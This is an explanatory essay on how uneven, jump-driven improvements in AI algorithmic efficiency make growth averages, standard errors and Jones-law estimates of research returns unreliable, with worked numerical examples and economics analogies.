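# Uneven Algorithmic Improvements in AI and How Much a Progress Series Can Tell Us

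## How AI software progress is measured and why the size of each step matters

AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more computation ("compute"), and partly because better network designs, training methods and data let developers get more out of each unit of compute. The second kind of improvement is usually called AI software progress, or algorithmic progress. Researchers measure it as software efficiency (A), the factor by which a method reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, compared with a reference method. If the reference method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some score and a newer method needs 100, the newer method has a software efficiency of 10.

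Charts of algorithmic efficiency usually show a smooth exponential. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their model assumes that efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate over time, so their result doesn't show that progress was smooth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examine whether progress consists of many small improvements or a few large ones. In their reconstruction, which rests on extrapolation, two innovations make up 88% of the logarithmic gain at 2023 levels of compute. The size of the steps matters because forecasters use past efficiency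 gains to estimate how much progress more research would bring, including research that AI systems might one day do themselves.

### Compute-equivalent gains and log increments

Researchers need a common unit to compare innovations, since there is no obvious way to convert between five extra points on a mathematics test and a slightly lower error in predicting text. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers train one model without the innovation, using compute C, and another with the innovation, using the same compute. They then estimate the larger amount of compute, C′, that the old method would have needed to match the better result. The gain is C′/C. In the paper's toy example, the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one with five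 times the training compute, so the gain is 5.

The same number can also be read as the factor by which a developer could cut training compute and keep performance unchanged. A method that gets the same result with half the compute has a gain of 2. The two readings agree only if the innovation is worth the same factor at every scale, which is why Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For many innovations f is roughly constant, but for a scale-dependent innovation it rises with C. Suppose an innovation has a gain of 3 in small training runs, and the gain grows with the cube root of compute. In runs a thousand times larger, the gain is 30 without any further innovation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates the difference in a 2026 newsletter essay with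 a line relating capability to compute. An ordinary innovation shifts the whole line sideways, while a scale-dependent one changes its slope.

Successive gains multiply, so a fivefold gain followed by a twofold gain makes a tenfold one, provided the innovations do not interfere with each other. Logarithms turn these products into sums. The log increment of a step is the natural logarithm of the factor by which A rose in it. The fivefold and twofold gains have log increments of 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to 2.30, the log increment of a tenfold gain. A rise in A from 1 to 10 and a rise from 10 to 100 each cut the compute needed by the same proportion and have the same log increment, but without logarithms the second would look ten times as important. On the log scale, a tenfold gain counts for slightly more than three doublings.

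An early measured series shows how this works. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and counted the arithmetic operations that later networks needed to reach its accuracy. By 2019 the figure had fallen 44-fold, which they describe as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Their record-holders, with the increments worked out from their cumulative factors, were these:

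| Network | Efficiency relative to AlexNet | Factor over previous record | Log increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.46 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 2.6 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 1.8 | 0.57 |

The increments sum to ln 44, or 3.78, and GoogLeNet alone accounts for nearly two fifths of that, which the 16-month doubling time doesn't show. Each row is a new network, which usually combines several innovations. The size of the largest step is also fairly sensitive to when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown note that if its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. GoogLeNet's step would account for the whole difference, shrinking from 1.46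 to about 1.09.

### The transformer and Chinchilla scaling

One of the two innovations that dominate the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues is a new network design, the transformer. Before 2017 the leading language systems were recurrent networks, above all the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which must finish processing each position in a text before starting the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrence with attention, an operation that lets each position draw directly on other positions in the text, so training can process a whole passage in parallel.

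The other is a correction to a budgeting rule. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on a larger model or on more training text. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (fragments of words). It outperformed Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute budget.

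### The Jones law and the returns to research

To get from a record of A to a forecast, one needs a theory of how research produces efficiency. Most of the literature borrows one from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

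The left side is the growth rate of A, which equals the log increment per unit of time. On the right side, I is research input, such as the number of researchers or the money spent on them, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes the returns to more research at any one moment. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles because researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how much harder new gains become as old ones accumulate. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research input can sustain.

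Now suppose that A and I both grow exponentially, at steady rates gA and gI. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. The right side grows at the rate λ·gI − β·gA, and setting this to zero gives

r = λ/β = gA/gI

The ratio r measures the returns to research. In the long run, software efficiency, A, grows by r per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in research input, so doubling the input eventually multiplies A by 2^r. If research input grew 100-fold over a decade while A grew 1,000-fold, then r = ln 1,000 / ln 100 = 6.91/4.61 = 1.5.

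Erdil and colleagues call this division of growth rates the naive method. It is exact under steady exponential growth and a good approximation if research input always rises and λ is large. It can mislead when λ is small, and they warn that in realistic cases it can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more. Estimating θ, β and λ separately takes at least four dated values of A, and more if the data are noisy, whereas the naive method needs only two average growth rates, which are often all that is available for AI. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, acknowledge that they have only an average growth rate for software quality and must therefore assume that progress ran at a constant pace.

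The value r = 1 has a special place in the debate because of what would happen if AI systems did all the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the argument in its simplest form. With a fixed stock of compute, c, the amount of automated research effort is proportional to how efficiently the AI systems run, so I = c·A. Putting this into the Jones law gives a growth rate of

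θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r exceeds 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. For example, if λ = 1.5 and β = 1, each doubling of A takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take about 3.4 years in total. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, so growth keeps slowing. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. Published estimates of r include values both above and below 1.

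The infinite series is too simple to take literally. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones law contains no hard limit on how much research can run in parallel, and that some experiments must wait for others to finish. Epoch AI adds that the argument treats thinking as the only input. If progress also depends on experiments, and the experiments need compute that software improvements do not save, the model overstates how easily a runaway could happen. The measurements also fit the model imperfectly, because the A in I = c·A concerns the efficiency of running AI systems, while many measured series, including the AlexNet one, concern the efficiency of training them. Still, most forecasts of a software-driven acceleration depend on r, and its numerator comes from the record of A.

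### Two histories with the same total

Consider two hypothetical decades of research, each with a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency (A) and a 100-fold rise in research input. In the even decade, A grows by 19% in each of the 40 quarters, a log increment of 0.17 per quarter. In the lumpy decade, one innovation brings a 50-fold gain, another brings a tenfold gain, and growth of 1.8% in each of the remaining 38 quarters doubles A. The total gain is the same, since 50 × 10 × 2 = 1,000. The naive estimate is 1.5 in both cases because the average growth rate over a period depends only on A's starting and ending values.

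The two decades no longer look alike if one step is removed from each. Without one of its forty steps, the even decade gives r = 1.46. Without the 50-fold innovation, the lumpy decade has a total gain of 20 and gives r = 0.65. For the lumpy decade, the conclusion about whether automated research would speed itself up or slow down therefore depends on a single innovation.

This does not make 0.65 the right estimate, because it leaves out large innovations that did happen, including the 50-fold one. A defender of the average can fairly argue that finding such rare, large innovations is the point of research. But one decade with two of them is weak evidence of how often they usually occur. If they arrive at random and average two per decade, about one decade in seven will have none and about one in seven will have four or more, even if research effort stays the same. Their typical size is just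 as hard to estimate from two examples.

Uneven progress also makes it harder to tell what caused the gains. An analyst has forty chances to check whether more research went along with more progress in the even decade, but effectively only two in the lumpy one. Either of those two advances may have had little to do with the research input in the denominator. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a transformer component that drew heavily on computer vision research. A count of language researchers would leave that work out. If an innovation is scale-dependent, part of its measured gain also comes from larger training runs.

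Erdil and colleagues call the average upward trend in such records drift, the small random fluctuations around it diffusion, and a large increase over a short period a jump. The even decade is pure drift, while jumps account for nine tenths of the lumpy decade's log gain. They caution that fitting a model with only drift and diffusion to a series that contains jumps can bias the estimated coefficients. The naive method does not distinguish between the two decades. Do they nonetheless give equally good grounds for predicting what the next doubling of research would produce?

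## What a few large jumps do to averages, standard errors and sample size

The even decade and the lumpy decade give very unequal grounds for prediction, and a simple probability model shows how unequal. The model splits each year's log increment into a steady gain, some ordinary noise and occasional jumps:

X = m + s·Z + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N

X is the log increment of one year, m is the steady gain, Z is a standard normal variable, and s sets the size of the ordinary noise. N, the number of jumps in the year, follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν, which means that jumps arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. Each J is the log increment of one jump. Statisticians call the jump part a compound Poisson process. Insurers use the same model for a year's claims, whose number and sizes are both random.

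### The mean and variance of a series with jumps

A year contains ν jumps on average, and the average jump adds a log increment of E[J], so the mean of X is m + νE[J].

The variance of the jump part has two sources. Jumps differ in size, which contributes ν·Var(J). Their number also differs from year to year. A Poisson count with mean ν has variance ν, and each extra jump shifts the total by E[J], so the varying count contributes ν·E[J]². The two terms add up to νE[J²], which gives

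mean = m + νE[J]

variance = s² + νE[J²]

Jump size affects the variance more than the mean, because the variance depends on the square of jump size. If jumps become half as frequent and twice as large in logs, the mean stays the same, but the jumps contribute twice as much variance.

In a field with m = 0.3, s = 0.1, ν = 0.2 and J = ln 10, software efficiency grows by about 35% in an ordinary year, and an innovation brings a tenfold gain once every five years on average. The annual log increment has a mean of 0.3 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.76 and a variance of 0.01 + 0.2 × 5.302 = 1.07. About 82% of years contain no jump, yet jumps account for 61% of the expected log growth.

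The standard error of an average over n independent years is √(variance/n). Over ten years, it is 0.33 with the jumps and 0.03 without them. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take 107 years of data with the jumps and one year without them.

### What an analyst would find in ten years of data

But the analyst doesn't know the true variance and has to estimate it from the same ten years. A ten-year record of this field contains two jumps on average, but the number varies a lot. The table gives the result for each number of jumps, with the usual 95% interval. For ten observations, this interval extends 2.26 estimated standard errors on either side of the average. The table assumes that the noise has its typical size and that no two jumps fall in the same year.

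| Jumps in ten years | Probability | Average log increment per year | Implied doubling time | Usual 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.30 | 28 months | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.53 | 16 months | 0.00 to 1.06 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.76 | 11 months | 0.06 to 1.46 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 0.99 | 8 months | 0.19 to 1.79 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 1.22 | 7 months | 0.37 to 2.07 |

The remaining 5% of decades contain five jumps or more. Overall, the interval includes the true value of 0.76 in roughly 85% of decades, not 95%. Nearly all the failures come from decades without a jump, which have a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%. Their interval of about 0.3 ± 0.07 is the narrowest in the table and the furthest below the true value.

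The error also affects estimates of the returns to research. Suppose research input grew 100-fold over the decade, as in the earlier example, which is 0.46 a year in logs. The true ratio of growth rates is then r = 0.76/0.46 = 1.65. An analyst whose decade held no jumps would estimate r at 0.65, give or take 0.16, and confidently conclude that r is below 1. An analyst whose decade held exactly two jumps would estimate r correctly, but with an interval from about 0.1 to 3.2.

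Measuring more often barely improves the estimate of average growth. If the analyst divides the decade into 120 months, the total gain and the number of jumps stay the same, so the standard error of yearly growth stays at 0.33. Monthly data do help date a jump and measure the steady gain between jumps. Only a longer record, or a second field whose jumps are independent, adds information about how often jumps occur.

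The estimated variance is itself unreliable. Excess kurtosis, usually written γ, measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are compared with a normal distribution, for which it is zero. In the jump model it equals νE[J⁴] divided by the squared variance, which in the example is 5.62/1.15, or about 4.9. Rosenthal, in *Mean Squared Error of Variance Estimators*, derives the typical error of a variance estimate from n independent observations. For the usual estimator, which divides by n − 1, his result simplifies to a relative error of

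√(2/(n − 1) + γ/n)

With ten yearly observations, the standard error of the sample variance is 84% of the true variance for the example series with jumps, compared with 47% for normal data. Monthly data over the same ten years would reduce it to 13% for a normal series but only to 71% for the series with jumps, because the excess kurtosis of that series' monthly increments is twelve times that of its yearly ones.

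An analyst who suspects jumps can do better by modelling them. Suppose the decade held two tenfold jumps and the analyst takes the steady gain and the jump size as known. For a count of two, the exact 95% Poisson interval is 0.24 to 7.2 jumps per decade, so average growth could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.96 a year. The interval is wide, but it accounts for the small number of events. For a decade without a jump, the same reasoning gives a 95% upper limit of three jumps per decade and hence growth of up to 0.99 a year, a range that includes the true value. In that case, however, the analyst has to assume a jump size, because the record contains no jump to measure.

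All of this assumes that jumps arrive at random, which is a neutral starting point but open to reasonable dispute. If a large innovation came exactly every five years, say because each needed a fixed amount of preparatory research, every decade would contain two and the ten-year standard error would fall back to 0.03. If one jump made another more likely soon afterwards, the error would exceed 0.33. Two or three events are too few to show which of these patterns holds.

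### Effective number, variance ratio and Taleb's kappa

Researchers can describe the loss of information in several ways, which answer different questions and can give very different numbers. The effective number of innovations describes how concentrated the observed gains are. For log increments x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

(x₁ + x₂ + …)² / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

The effective number is 40 for the even decade but only 2.3 for the lumpy decade, and 3.8 for the five record-holding networks after AlexNet.

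If every innovation in a record arrives independently at random, the effective number also gives a rough standard error. The variance of the total log gain is then the expected sum of the squared increments, which we can estimate with the observed sum. The relative standard error of the total is therefore about one divided by the square root of the effective number, or 16% for the even decade and 66% for the lumpy one. Even with research input known exactly, the naive estimate of r = 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.24 in the even decade and about 1 in the lumpy one.

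The effective number depends on how the analyst divides the record. A decade of the running example with exactly two jumps has an effective number of 4.1 if each year counts as one increment. If the analyst separates the jumps from the steady gain and splits it into ever smaller pieces, the number rises to about 5.4. Two records are comparable only if their compilers divided them in a similar way.

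The variance ratio is the variance of a series divided by its variance without the jumps. In the example it is 1.07/0.01, or 107. Dividing the length of the record by this ratio gives an effective sample size of 0.09 years, so ten years with jumps determine average growth about as precisely as five weeks without them. The ratio is this large partly because the steady component varies so little. If s were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the ratio would be 13. The analyst can't gain precision by deleting the jumps, because the remaining series has a mean of 0.3 and the question is about the mean with jumps, 0.76.

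Another approach sets aside how large the yearly variation is and asks how fast averaging reduces it. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposed a measure for this, κ (kappa). Let M(n) be the expected absolute distance between the sum of n observations and its mean. Then κ is the number that satisfies

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ))

For normal data, M(n) grows with the square root of n and κ is 0. If κ is 1, M(n) grows in proportion to n, and averaging more observations does not improve precision. As a rule of thumb, Taleb considers the normal approximation highly unreliable once κ exceeds 0.15.

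In the running example, κ is about 0.12 over ten years. It takes 13 years of data to reduce the error of the average by the same proportion as ten years would for a normal series with the same M(1). That is a small increase, given a variance ratio of 107. Jumps of a fixed size have a finite variance, so averaging reduces their effect at close to the normal rate, but there is far more variation to remove. A forecaster who looked only at κ would miss this and think the decade fairly informative.

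Some published conversions from κ to sample size need correcting. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of financial returns, Taleb's exact expression for M(n) gives 44 as the number of observations needed to match 30 normal ones, not the 120 he states. The 120 comes from a shortcut formula that doesn't follow from the definition of κ.

Effective sample size can also shrink when explanatory variables such as research spending and training compute rise together, because a regression then cannot separate their effects. This problem can arise even when progress is perfectly smooth.

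### Jumps with infinite variance

Real innovations differ in size, and the variance formula fails if very large ones are common enough. Suppose the probability of a log increment above x falls in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large. The distribution then has a power-law tail with tail index α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2 or less, E[J²] is infinite, and if α is 1 or less, E[J] is infinite too.

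When the tail exponent is between 1 and 2, the jumps have a finite average but infinite variance. An analyst can still compute a standard error from the data, but it has no true value to estimate. The estimated variance keeps growing as the record gets longer, because occasionally a new jump is far larger than all the earlier ones.

Sums of many such increments approach a non-normal stable distribution. Stable distributions keep their shape when independent copies are added together, and the normal distribution is the one with α = 2. Erdil and colleagues use stable distributions to allow for heavier tails than the normal in series such as the record of Stockfish, a chess engine.

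For a stable law with α above 1, M(n) grows as n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the error of the average, which shrinks as

n^(1/α − 1)

At α = 2 this is the inverse square root, and halving the error takes four times as much data. At α = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much. At α = 1.25 it takes 32 times as much. The largest jump explains the slow rate. The largest of n jumps is typically about the size that any one draw has a 1/n chance of reaching, which is of order n^(1/α). That jump alone shifts the average by an amount of order n^(1/α − 1), the same order as the total error.

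These rates describe the limit that sums of power-law jumps approach, and they can be too optimistic for short records. Taleb's table of κ includes the Pareto distribution, the simplest one-sided power law. For a tail index of 1.5, the table implies that the average of 30 Pareto observations has 41% of the error of a single observation. The figure is 32% for the stable law with the same index and 18% for a normal distribution.

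### Why averaging smooths an economy but not one field

Economists faced a version of this problem when they asked why whole economies fluctuate. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) starts from the argument that independent shocks to individual firms should cancel out. If N firms are the same size and each firm's output varies by 12% a year, total output varies by 12% divided by the square root of N. With a million firms, that is 0.012% a year, far too little to explain observed fluctuations of around 1%.

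Firms differ in size, however, and their sizes follow a power law. Gabaix cites an estimate of 1.059 for its exponent in the United States, which is close to 1. For an exponent ζ between 1 and 2, the largest firm's share of the economy shrinks only as N^(−(1−1/ζ)), where N is the number of firms, and total fluctuations shrink at the same rate. When ζ is exactly 1, they shrink as 1/ln N. With a million firms, 1/√N is 1/1,000, while 1/ln N is about 1/14.

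The key quantity is h, the square root of the sum of squared firm shares. Gabaix puts it at 5.3% for the United States in 2008, measuring each firm's share as its sales divided by GDP. Multiplying h by 12% gives predicted productivity fluctuations of 0.63% a year before any amplification. In his regressions, shocks to the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth. An economy of 356 equal firms would have the same h, since 1/0.053² = 356. The effective number of innovations is calculated the same way, using shares of log progress instead of shares of output.

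Even so, 356 is large compared with the effective number of innovations in an AI record. Suppose an economy has 1,000 equally large sectors, each progressing independently as in the running example, and its growth is the average of sector growth. A tenfold jump in one sector then adds only 0.0023 to the economy's log increment. The economy has 2,000 jumps in an average decade, and the ten-year standard error falls from 0.33 for one sector to 0.01 for the economy. Total growth therefore looks almost smooth even though each sector is as uneven as before.

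The Jones law came from work on whole economies, where the average growth rate combines many separate improvements and other sectors dilute a jump in any one of them. Analysts who apply the same method to a single technology lose most of that averaging. When the transformer replaced recurrent networks, for example, it affected most language modelling within a few years. Adding related AI fields to the average would help less than adding the same number of independent fields, because related fields share innovations such as residual connections.

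Country size has a similar effect. Di Giovanni and Levchenko, in *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies*, study a model of the world's 50 largest economies in which firm sizes follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. Smaller countries have fewer firms, so their economies fluctuate more. By analogy, a research field resembles a very small country with one or two dominant employers.

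### Heavy tails in factors and in logarithms

The power law for firms describes their actual sizes, which add up to total output. For software efficiency, the analyst adds log increments instead, and taking logarithms makes most heavy tails much milder. If the chance that an innovation multiplies efficiency by more than F is F^(−ζ), then the chance that its log increment exceeds x is e^(−ζx). This is an exponential distribution, which has a finite mean and variance. Even at ζ = 1, where the average factor is infinite, the log increment has a mean and variance of 1.

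For the log increments to have a tail index of 1.5, the improvement factors would need an extraordinarily heavy tail. If jumps of tenfold or more followed such a law, about one in 32 of them would be a gain of at least ten billion times, which is ten times as large in logs as a tenfold gain. No field is likely to have that much inefficiency to remove, so an infinite variance is at most an approximation over a limited range of sizes. A jump of ordinary size can still be very large compared with the steady progress around it, which is enough for a stable law to describe a short record better than a normal one.

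Estimates from a short record can be imprecise even when the variance is finite. Suppose the log increments of the jumps in the running example are exponentially distributed with the same average, ln 10. Mean growth stays at 0.76, but the ten-year standard error rises from 0.33 to 0.46. Excess kurtosis rises from 4.9 to about 30, and the relative error of the estimated variance rises from 84% to about 180%.

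It is hard to tell from a handful of jumps which kind of tail a record has. In an introduction to power laws, Gabaix gives the standard error of an exponent fitted by a common regression method as the exponent times √(2/N), where N is the number of observations. For 184 cities with an exponent near 1, the error is about 0.11. For five jumps and an estimated exponent of 1.5, the formula gives 0.95, though it is only rough for so few observations. The data would then be compatible with an infinite mean, an infinite variance or neither.

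Small improvements don't add to N in that formula, because only observations above the cutoff where the power law begins enter the estimate (*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*). A log of a hundred minor improvements and three large ones therefore contains three observations of the tail. Lowering the cutoff might add a few more, but it risks including innovations of a different kind. The estimate may also be biased, since *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) reports that estimates from samples tend to make tails look thinner than they are.

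Formal tests of a tail's shape need far more data than a record of AI progress offers. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) reports simulations of eight tests for distinguishing a Pareto tail from an exponential one. With 100 observations and the heaviest tail simulated, the tests detected the difference in 89% to 96% of samples. With a milder tail, they detected it in only 22% to 33%, even with 200 observations.

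The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is normally distributed, is harder still to rule out. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) calls it notoriously difficult to tell from a power law. In the simulations of *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), choosing whichever of the two fitted better was wrong uncomfortably often at moderate sample sizes. Adding an "undecided" category cut the mistakes to a few per thousand. With only three or four jumps, the result would almost certainly be "undecided".

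Taleb argues that the choice between a lognormal and a power law often matters little for estimating an average, since a lognormal with high variance behaves much like a power law in samples of realistic size. The choice matters more for forecasting the largest future gains. An analyst who has seen two roughly tenfold jumps could model all jumps as tenfold, which would rule out a single thousandfold gain. If the logarithms of the jumps instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, one jump in twenty would be at least thousandfold, and the chance of seeing one in the next decade would be nearly 10%.

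## How the timing of a jump changes a fitted research elasticity

A decade's average growth rate is the same whether a jump came in its first year or its last. But the date affects estimates of β, the exponent in the Jones law for how much harder new gains become, because they compare growth early in a record with growth later on. An early jump makes progress seem to slow down, and a late one makes it seem to speed up. The Jones law has no term for luck, so fitting it to such a record attributes the change of pace to research input or to β. The fitted curve of ln A against time then bends because of a step in the data.

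### The two-window estimate of β

Suppose software efficiency grows at an average log rate of g₁ a year in one period and g₂ in a later one. Taking logarithms of the Jones law in each period and subtracting removes the constant θ:

ln g₂ − ln g₁ = λ(ln I₂ − ln I₁) − β(ln A₂ − ln A₁)

Solving for β gives

β = [λ(ln I₂ − ln I₁) − (ln g₂ − ln g₁)] / (ln A₂ − ln A₁)

If research input doubled and growth stayed the same, each unit of research must have become half as productive. The formula divides that loss, in logs, by the progress made over the same period.

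*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made this way of measuring research well known. It reports that doubling the density of computer chips at the traditional pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The 2017 working-paper version sets λ to 1 and defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of A. For chips, A grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, which gives β = 0.2 and r = 5. For the US economy, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, and the paper estimates β at 3.4, or r = 0.3.

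### One tenfold jump in ten years

An analyst might split a ten-year record into two five-year windows and take ln A at the midpoint of each. In this example, background growth is 0.3 a year in logs, research input doubles every five years, and λ is 1.

Without a jump, growth is the same in both windows, and ln A rises by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 between the midpoints. The estimate is β = 0.693/1.5 = 0.46, so r = 2.2.

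If a tenfold jump in year 1 adds 2.303 to ln A, average growth in the first window becomes (1.5 + 2.303)/5 = 0.76 a year, while growth in the second window stays at 0.3. The log of the growth rate falls by ln(0.76/0.3) = 0.93. The rise in ln A between midpoints is still 1.5 because the jump comes before the first midpoint. The estimate becomes (0.693 + 0.93)/1.5 = 1.08, and r falls to 0.92.

If the same jump comes in year 9, the log growth rate rises by 0.93 instead of falling, and β = (0.693 − 0.93)/1.5 = −0.16. A negative β means each gain makes the next one easier, so growth would speed up without limit even with constant research input. The long-run ratio λ/β then has no sensible meaning.

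| Year of the jump | Change in log growth rate | Rise in ln A between midpoints | Estimated β | r = 1/β | Naive r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.50 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | −0.93 | 1.50 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 3.8 |
| 4 | −0.93 | 3.80 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 7 | +0.93 | 3.80 | −0.06 | none | 3.8 |
| 9 | +0.93 | 1.50 | −0.16 | none | 3.8 |

The naive estimate divides average growth of 0.53 a year by input growth of 0.139 a year, which gives 3.8. This result is the same wherever the jump falls within the record. If the innovation had come a month before the record began, the estimate would be 2.2.

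The example generously assumes that background growth continues at 0.3 after the jump. If the Jones law held with β = 0.46, a tenfold rise in A would cut later growth to about a third of what it would have been. With a jump at the start of the record, the two-window estimate would be about 2.4 instead of 1.08, because this later slowdown adds to the apparent slowdown. With a jump at the start of year 10, the estimate would still be negative.

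Part of the problem is the formula itself. Erdil and colleagues recommend never using it, because it treats average growth over a window as if it were growth at one moment. The resulting error is only a few percent for the US economy, where the windows are a decade long and about a century apart, but it can be large when windows are long relative to the gap between them. They prefer the exact solution of the Jones law, which for λ = 1 requires the rise in A^β in each window to be proportional to the total research input in that window. In the example, the second window has twice the input of the first, so

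(A₁₀^β − A₅^β) / (A₅^β − A₀^β) = 2

where the subscripts are years. Without a jump this again gives β = 0.46. With a jump anywhere in the first window it gives 0.70, or r = 1.4, and with a jump anywhere in the second it gives −0.09. The exact solution removes the dependence on where in a window the jump falls, but it still matters a great deal which window that is.

Published estimates are sometimes negative too, although a jump need not be the cause. The working paper on ideas gives two estimates of β for cotton yields, 2.5 and −0.9, which differ in the research spending they count. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) adjusts research spending for wages in two other ways, which change the negative estimate to −1.7 and −1.8. When A grows slowly, the denominator is small, so modest errors in the numerator have large effects.

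Bloom and colleagues smooth their crop yields before they calculate growth. This makes sense for weather, because yields usually recover after a bad harvest. But smoothing spreads a permanent jump over the neighbouring years, so a single step becomes a gradual acceleration followed by a gradual slowdown. The slowdown then counts as evidence of diminishing returns in the estimate of β.

### Leverage and influence

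An analyst could use all ten years separately instead of averaging them into two windows. With λ still fixed at 1, the analyst would regress the log of each year's growth, minus the log of research input, on ln A at the start of the year. The slope is −β. Without a jump, all ten points lie exactly on a line with β = 0.46.

With a jump in year 1, the regression gives β = 0.67 and r = 1.5. The usual standard error for β is 0.05, and the line explains 96% of the variation. The 95% interval for β runs from 0.56 to 0.77, which excludes 0.46, the value that fits the other nine years exactly. With the jump in year 10, β is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.23, and r is about 14. Dropping the jump year gives β = 0.46 in both cases.

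Leverage measures how far a point's explanatory variable lies from the average of the others, and influence measures how much the estimate changes if the analyst deletes the point. When the jump comes in year 1, ln A is 0 in that year and between 2.6 and 5.0 in the other nine. Year 1 then has a leverage of 0.74, where the maximum is 1 and the average for this regression is 0.2. The fitted line has to pass close to that point, so both the residual and the standard error are small. When the jump comes in year 10, that year has a leverage of 0.35 and the line passes far from it, so the standard error is larger and gives some indication that the estimate is unreliable.

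Large samples can have the same weakness. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) presents a fast way to find the few observations whose removal would change an estimate most. In a regression, these observations have both a large residual and an unusual value of the explanatory variable. One example is a trial of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03.

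Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity can arise even in a correctly specified model, may persist as the sample grows, and does not show up in standard errors. They advise treating fragile results as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them. This applies to forecasters because the next decade of AI research is a different population from the years used to fit the model.

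Their approximation works best when removing a small share of a large sample. For the jump in year 1, it would predict that deleting that year changes β by 0.05, but the actual change is 0.20. With so few observations, it is easier to delete each year in turn and rerun the regression.

So far λ has been fixed at 1. Estimating it along with β is harder because research input and software efficiency usually rise together. Erdil and colleagues calculate that if ln A and ln I have correlation ρ, the effective sample size for separating β from λ is multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the US productivity data the correlation is 0.974, which reduces 67 annual observations to about three. When they fitted those data, they could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. Setting λ to 1 is therefore an assumption that can barely be tested with the data.

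In the ten-year example without a jump, ln A and ln I are perfectly correlated, so no regression can separate their effects. A jump in year 1 lowers the correlation to 0.90, which raises the effective sample size from zero to about two. All of that added information comes from one event, so if luck determined its date, the separate estimates of β and λ mostly reflect luck.

### Periods without progress

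Regressions like these use the logarithm of the growth rate, so they can't be run if growth is zero in even one year, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not use this regression for it. The two-window estimate has the same problem. If background growth in the example were zero, β would be plus infinity for a jump in the first window and minus infinity for a jump in the second.

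Very slow progress also causes problems for a regression on log growth. Annual growth of 0.001 differs from growth of 0.01 by 2.3 in logs, the same as the difference between 0.1 and 1. But the first difference changes A by less than 1%, while the second multiplies it by about 2.5. The regression therefore gives small errors in slow years as much weight as major innovations.

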